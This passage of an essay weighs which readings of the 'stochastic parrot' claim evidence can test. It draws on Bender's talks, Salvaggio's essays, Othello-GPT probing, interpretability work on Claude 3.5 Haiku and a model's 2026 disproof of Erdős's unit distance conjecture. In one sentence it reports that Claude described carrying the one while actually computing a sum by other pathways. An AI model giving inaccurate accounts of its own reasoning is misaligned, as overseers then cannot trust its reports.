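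Mandelkern and Linzen give performance as little weight as Bender does. Someone whose beliefs about elms are mostly false still refers to elms, and a bad language model might too. So one can agree that performance is the wrong test and still conclude that a model's words refer to the world. The reply counters one argument against the grounding reading, but it is no reason to prefer that reading to its rivals.

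### Machines with a little intent

*Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (Bender, 2024), the slides of a talk, applies the idea of communicative intent to a series of devices, although such intent might seem impossible to test. A metal sign reading "dogs must be carried" has no intent and only represents the intent of the people responsible for it. A calculator is probably similar. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, could at most intend to produce engaging text, which Bender considers too far removed from what its sentences mean.

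However, she credits a type of flight-information program from around 1990 with two intents: to ask for the details of a trip, which correspond to entries in its database, and to provide the flights that match. Such a program can even recognize a user's intent, within the limits of what it can do. According to the slides, ChatGPT cannot do so at all.

These examples suggest that Bender looks for a connection between what a sentence conventionally means and what the program stores or does. Anyone who knows how a system works can check for that connection, so the intent reading is testable in this form. It may also now be false of some systems. A developer can connect a language model to an airline's database so that the model asks for a travel date and uses the answer to search for flights. By the standard Bender applied to the older program, the combined system appears to have the same modest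 intents. She could reply that these intents belong to the surrounding software or to its developers, but the same would then be true of the older program.

### Who answers for the text

In her slides, Bender also explains why accountability matters to meaning. When people say something, they go on record. If it turns out to be false, they were either lying or misinformed, and others can hold it against them. Bender asks who is accountable when a machine produces the sentence. She suggests that an organization with no control over the content will hardly want to be accountable for it.

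This part of the reply is independent of performance, because a court cannot fine a model, even one that is right 99 times in a hundred. But as a description of the world, "nobody answers for the text" is falsifiable and sometimes false. In one of Bender's own examples, from February 2024, Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's text by honouring a policy on bereavement fares that the chatbot had produced.

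Defenders can retreat to the claim that a model is never responsible for its output, which was true in the Air Canada case too. They can also turn this description into a demand that companies take responsibility for what their models produce. Gebru's recent statements mostly make this demand. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology executives of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system and never to the system. No experiment can refute a demand or a recommendation, but this isn't a flaw, because neither is a prediction.

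### "And so r u"

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people make this comparison "ridiculously frequently". She said they want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their estimate of themselves to match.

Bender's main answer is that the retort is dehumanizing. She writes in her slides that the people who make it surely perceive their own agency when they speak, but cast doubt on whether the person they are talking to has any. The slides refer to her *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2024), which lists six ways the practice of AI dehumanizes people.

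If the retort means that people string words together without meaning anything, this answer is fair, and hardly anybody believes such a thing about themselves. But the retort can also be an argument that takes human understanding for granted:

1. If producing language by predicting the next word rules out understanding, it does so in people as well as in machines.
2. People may produce language in something like this way.
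3. People understand language.
4. So producing language in this way may be compatible with understanding.

People who make this argument don't deny anyone's humanity, since they affirm it in the third step. Calling the argument dehumanizing does not show which step is wrong. The philosopher Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers in *Unsafe AI for Education*, raised the second step when he asked how we know we are not doing something similar, given how little we understand our own cognition.

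Bender has a factual answer to that. She told Farrow that when people hear a language they know, they always take in the form together with guesses about what the speaker is trying to convey. On WHYY she added that people reuse one another's phrases because the phrases mean something to them. In a 2022 panel discussion with Manning, which Weil describes, she argued that children learn language in their relationships with caregivers, while Manning compared children's learning to a language model's. Evidence could count for or against these claims about human psychology. They would answer the retort better than the charge of dehumanization does.

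### Keeping the critique and dropping the phrase

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, published in February 2026, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio granted that the new "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in many steps and write their own code, are more capable and handle complex tasks efficiently. But he wrote that the parrot frame still "holds", and called such systems stochastic flocks because they stack many parrots together.

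His objections apply even when the software works. He imagines a household finance calculator that works for the single man who had a model write it, but contains a fixed number that leads to overdraft fees when a single mother uses it. Code that runs can still contain somebody's careless assumptions, and when many agents have contributed to it, people find it harder to trace the error or say who is responsible.

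He later stopped using the phrase for agentic systems. In *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he does not disagree with the metaphor, but that many people stop listening once they hear it. He maintains that expert criticism of language models never depended on their being useless, so showing that they are useful refutes none of it. This is true of criticism about labour, energy use or accountability, but not of some other claims associated with the phrase, such as Bender and Koller's mistaken prediction about simple sums.

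In October 2026, Salvaggio went through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence. His *🎯🦜* (2026) gives his own version of a stochastic parrot, a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and operates without accountability. This keeps the intent and accountability readings and leaves out the other two, and he says it probably differs from the original claim. He most doubts the passage's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. His doubt rests on a fact about training, so for him at least, that part of the passage is open to evidence.

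Another of his arguments is harder to test. A model that can look up a timetable may be able to confirm that a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, since the timetable reaches the model as text, like any other prompt. Searle said much the same about the robot's camera. But everything reaches a digital computer as symbols of some kind, so by this standard no connection to the world could count as grounding. Bender and Koller did not go that far, and neither did Bender when she credited a program with intents because it had a database of flights.

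### What the reply gives up

If no performance can count against a claim, the claim cannot predict any performance. Someone who holds only that models lack communicative intent, or that nobody is accountable for their text, has no reason to expect a model to fail at translating a contract or finding a bug. Any such expectation needs a further premise, which evidence can refute. The same is true of the prediction that the octopus would be no help against the bear.

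Bender does make predictions about performance. She told TIME that anyone who expects a machine-learning system to learn things not in its training data is "expecting magic". Whether this rules anything out depends on what "in" means. Suppose a model learns from a million worked sums and then correctly adds two numbers that appear in none of them. If the answer was not in the data, the prediction has failed. If the answer counts as being in the data because the data contained the general pattern of addition, then the prediction allows a model to learn anything that follows from a pattern in its data, which could be a great deal.

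She has also said repeatedly that when a model's output is correct, this is "just by chance". In a lecture that The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports, she compared asking a model with asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows one of twenty stock answers at random. Taken literally, this is easy to test. On an exam of 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

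√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3.

A score of 90 on unseen questions would be fifteen standard deviations above the average, and no one would put that down to luck.

Bender may mean instead that nothing in the system aims at the truth, so that true sentences are a by-product of predicting likely ones. But a model that imitates mostly accurate text could still be right most of the time, and "by chance" would then be a misleading description. This version of the claim may well be true of some models, but we can't tell from it whether they will be wrong half the time or once in a thousand answers. Bender rightly warns in her slides that one correct answer does not mean the next will be correct, but finding out how often it will be requires checking a large number of answers.

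## Which parts of the claim evidence can reach

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains several predictions that anyone can check. The mistaken prediction about "Three plus five equals" came from an appendix in which Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 those words and let it continue five times. GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number.

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. The model was reliable at two-digit arithmetic, usually right with three digits, and sometimes right with four or five. The researchers searched the training data for the three-digit sums in their test and found almost none, so memorized sums cannot explain the scores. Bender and Koller's prediction that no pure language model could do such sums was therefore already false when they presented it in July 2020.

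The bear test is harder to score. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 how to fight off a bear with sticks, one of its five answers was to punch the bear and then run to the store. Gyges's essay cites sensible replies by GPT-4 to similar practical questions. Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of text a system sees is irrelevant to their point, so a defender cannot object that GPT-4 has read survival guides while the octopus heard only small talk. A better objection is that GPT-4's training went beyond predicting text, so its success does not refute a claim about pure language models.

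Building the coconut catapult is a poor test as it stands, because a person without hands couldn't do it either, however much they knew. If the test is instead to suggest improvements to the design, it resembles the bear test.

Bender and Koller also named a result that would count against their conclusion that nobody can learn meaning from form. Some translation programs of the time learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences to compare. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But in the next sentence they added that their argument would then imply, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender who accepts this implication can keep the conclusion however accurate the programs become.

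### Testing for surface statistics

The mechanism reading is the easiest of the four to refute, because it describes how a model works. Researchers can test it with tasks in which the surface patterns of ordinary text lead away from the right answer. Zimmerman and colleagues used invented languages in this way to test the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which allows only surface patterns as explanations.

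The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen. Qwen ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps. Each setup produced 50 answers to each task. The prompts described the rules of a language but gave no examples of correct output.

In the simplest tasks, the models wrote stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed letter pairs rare in English, such as "qw", but still asked for ordinary English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models just repeat what they have recently seen, the second and third prompts should produce similar shares of rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share was 0% with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third.

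This result alone would not convince a determined sceptic, since a model could produce it by following a fairly shallow rule to copy the listed pairs when the prompt asks for a new language. The translation tasks are harder to explain that way. In one, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second, so a model that copies a verb's ending gets the tense wrong. A correct translation also requires following about a dozen other rules at once. In a still harder task, the correct answer consists mainly of digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt.

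On the hardest task, Qwen in thinking mode had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen sometimes produced an exactly correct translation. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

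The strong hypothesis covers everything a model does, so one clear exception would refute it, and an exact translation under these rules looks like one. The evidence is weaker for the bare language models that the 2021 paper described. Llama, the only model in the study that was close to a pure text predictor, did worst. It beat random strings on the easier translation task, but its stories in the new language contained hardly any of the required letter pairs.

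Models can also fail badly at invented languages. *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025) includes a transcript in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tries to learn one by talking to a speaker. It produces more than twenty invalid sentences in a row, reshuffling the same five words, and ends up repeating a sentence that has already failed. We would expect this from a system that only recombines symbols. But nobody had told Gemini the rules, and people might do poorly too, so the failure is only weak evidence for the mechanism reading.

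### Looking for world models

The other way to test the mechanism reading is to examine the model's internals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the classic example, a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on the board game Othello. Li's team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorize.

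To find out how it did this, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to read the model's internal activity and predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This does not show that the model uses a representation of the board, because the probe might have extracted the list of moves and computed the board itself. So the researchers edited the internal activity, for example to turn a black square white, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

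Othello-GPT therefore has a world model of the board, although its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. So the 2021 paper's reason for denying that language models have world models fails. But we can learn little about whether a chatbot represents bridges and rivers from a small model that represents one board game.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", the word "rabbit" was active internally before the line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Although the model produced one word at a time, some of its word choices depended on a word it had not yet written.

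To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that the last digit was 5. This method is neither recall of a memorized answer nor the procedure taught at school. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do. Its explanation didn't match the method it had used, so a model's account of its reasoning is poor evidence for or against the mechanism reading.

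The best contrary evidence comes from physics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a model that was trained on simulated planetary orbits and learned to predict them accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. If the model had found the law of gravitation, this search should have recovered it, but the formulas made no physical sense and differed from one sample to another. The researchers concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb that worked for its original task but did not carry over.

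This result is a reason not to infer a world model from accurate predictions, but it does not show that language models never have one. Kepler also described the planets' orbits without knowing the law of gravitation, yet he had some picture of the solar system. A model can likewise represent where things are without representing why they move. Researchers therefore have to ask whether a particular model has a world model of a particular subject. The mechanism reading is false as a claim about all language models, but it may be true of how a given model handles a given task, and researchers can test this with experiments like these.

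### What counts as more than form

The grounding reading applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning if its training data also included photographs paired with text, or information on whether a conversation had succeeded. They defined the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Training on code alone provides no examples of that function being applied, so they predicted that a model trained this way could not give a program's output.

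Bender and Koller conceded that tests in the code would give a model partial grounding, provided a developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This concession matters much more now than in 2020. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe how developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, by rewarding them when a program can verify their answers. If the task is to write code and the reward depends on running it, the model learns from both the program and what the program does. Those are the two sides of meaning in Java under Bender and Koller's definition. Their argument gives no reason to think that such a model cannot learn that meaning.

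Captioned photographs do something similar for words like "dog", though less completely, because a photograph shows the dog but not what the caption's writer wanted to convey.

Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, are a more difficult case. Their verdicts can ground a model only if mathematics counts as something outside language. Bender and Koller allow people to have intents about "abstract worlds" such as bank accounts and file systems, and it is hard to see why numbers would be different. But a proof checker tests only whether a formal statement follows from the axioms. Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Training with a checker could teach a model which formal proofs are valid without teaching it what mathematicians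 mean by their informal words.

Kempt and Lavie still think reasoning models lack grounding, because the models have no sensory experience of the world. They consider the parrot metaphor apt for earlier models but misleading for reasoning models, which gain information from their own written steps. Their disagreement with Bender and Koller's concession is mostly about the word "grounding", so no experiment will resolve it until both sides use it in the same way.

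Bender and Koller describe a test that could refute their claim about models trained on form alone. A model would be trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, then shown a new photograph and asked how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller predict that it would fail. They admit that the test seems "patently unfair" because the link is missing, but argue that the model would need that link to know what "dog" means. Many of today's chatbots cannot serve as subjects because they have learned from images with captions.

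A model could conceivably pass this test. It might learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow, and from photographs that one kind of colour lies between two others, then match the two patterns to work out which word goes with which colour. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some philosophers answer the octopus argument with structural similarities of this kind, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies that found them in models' representations of colours and directions. Bender and Koller would reply that similarity is only "a weak reflection of actual meaning". They may be right, but their prediction would still be false if a model could use the similarity to count the dogs.

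### Evidence of intent

To refute the intent reading, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents what a text is meant to convey to its reader, then edit that state and see whether the model tries to convey something else. The study of Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" used the right method, but its result is not enough because the plan is about a word and not a message.

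Intentions also need some stability. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They think this depends on whether a model's outputs are consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. So far nobody has refuted the intent reading, but evidence could still do so.

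### The unit distance proof

One example shows how differently the same achievement can bear on the four readings. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does a little better, with about

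n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model proved that some arrangements do. For infinitely many n, they have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified the proof. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof uses more complicated number systems, whose members one can picture as points with f complex coordinates. For the Gaussian integers, f is 1. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

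1. Find many numbers in the system whose coordinates all have absolute value 1.
2. Adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly one unit in every coordinate.
3. Keep a single coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point in the plane, so this gives a flat arrangement with many unit distances.
4. Show that the arrangement has at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f.

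It follows that

log(2 × pairs) / log(points) ≥ log B / log A > 1.

The exponent therefore stays above 1 by a fixed amount no matter how large f gets. That amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof, and the mathematician Will Sawin later raised it to 0.014.

Sawin also explains why people had missed this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one number system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives essentially Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let f grow.

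This is strong evidence against the mechanism reading. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a surface imitator of the existing literature would have tried to prove it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that assumes only two earlier theorems. The checker rejects any step it can't verify, so the proof's coherence can't be an illusion of the kind that Bender and her co-authors described in 2021, where readers supply the meaning themselves.

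One objection is that the model only combined existing ideas. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote the companion paper with eight others, guesses that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof. These are reasonable comments on its originality. But applying number theory to a geometric problem and getting every step right differs from recombining phrases. If "recombination" covers both, the mechanism reading no longer rules anything out.

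Another objection is that the success was picked from many attempts. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. That matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the next proof, but it does little to defend the strong hypothesis, which allows no exceptions. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) also reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the same central idea without internet access, over 15 rounds of work, so the idea was not a fluke of one model.

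People have also disputed how much of the work the model did. Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus calls the proof AI-assisted, but Gasarch sides with the mathematicians, who call it AI-generated. Alon and colleagues state that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the presentation with another AI tool's help.

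The proof has less to do with the other readings:

| Reading | Effect of the proof | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Counts strongly against it | Surface patterns are a very poor explanation of a valid proof that contradicts what most experts believed |
| Grounding | None | The reading covers only systems trained purely on form, and reasoning models usually have other training as well |
| Intent | None | The proof is valid whether or not the model meant to tell anybody anything |
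| Accountability | Counts against it in this case | A company published the proof under its own name, and nine mathematicians vouched for a version of it |

The last row needs some qualification. OpenAI listed itself as the only author, so readers who find a mistake know which company is responsible but not which person. Gasarch suggested that perhaps the three researchers who ran the model and checked the result should have been authors. Bubeck replied in the comments that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

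Credit is less clear than blame. Wood points out that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Colleagues would assume that human authors who did this had found the ideas independently, but they cannot assume the same of a model that was probably trained on nearly everything. She thinks mathematicians need to agree on new rules for citing sources when an AI has suggested the ideas.
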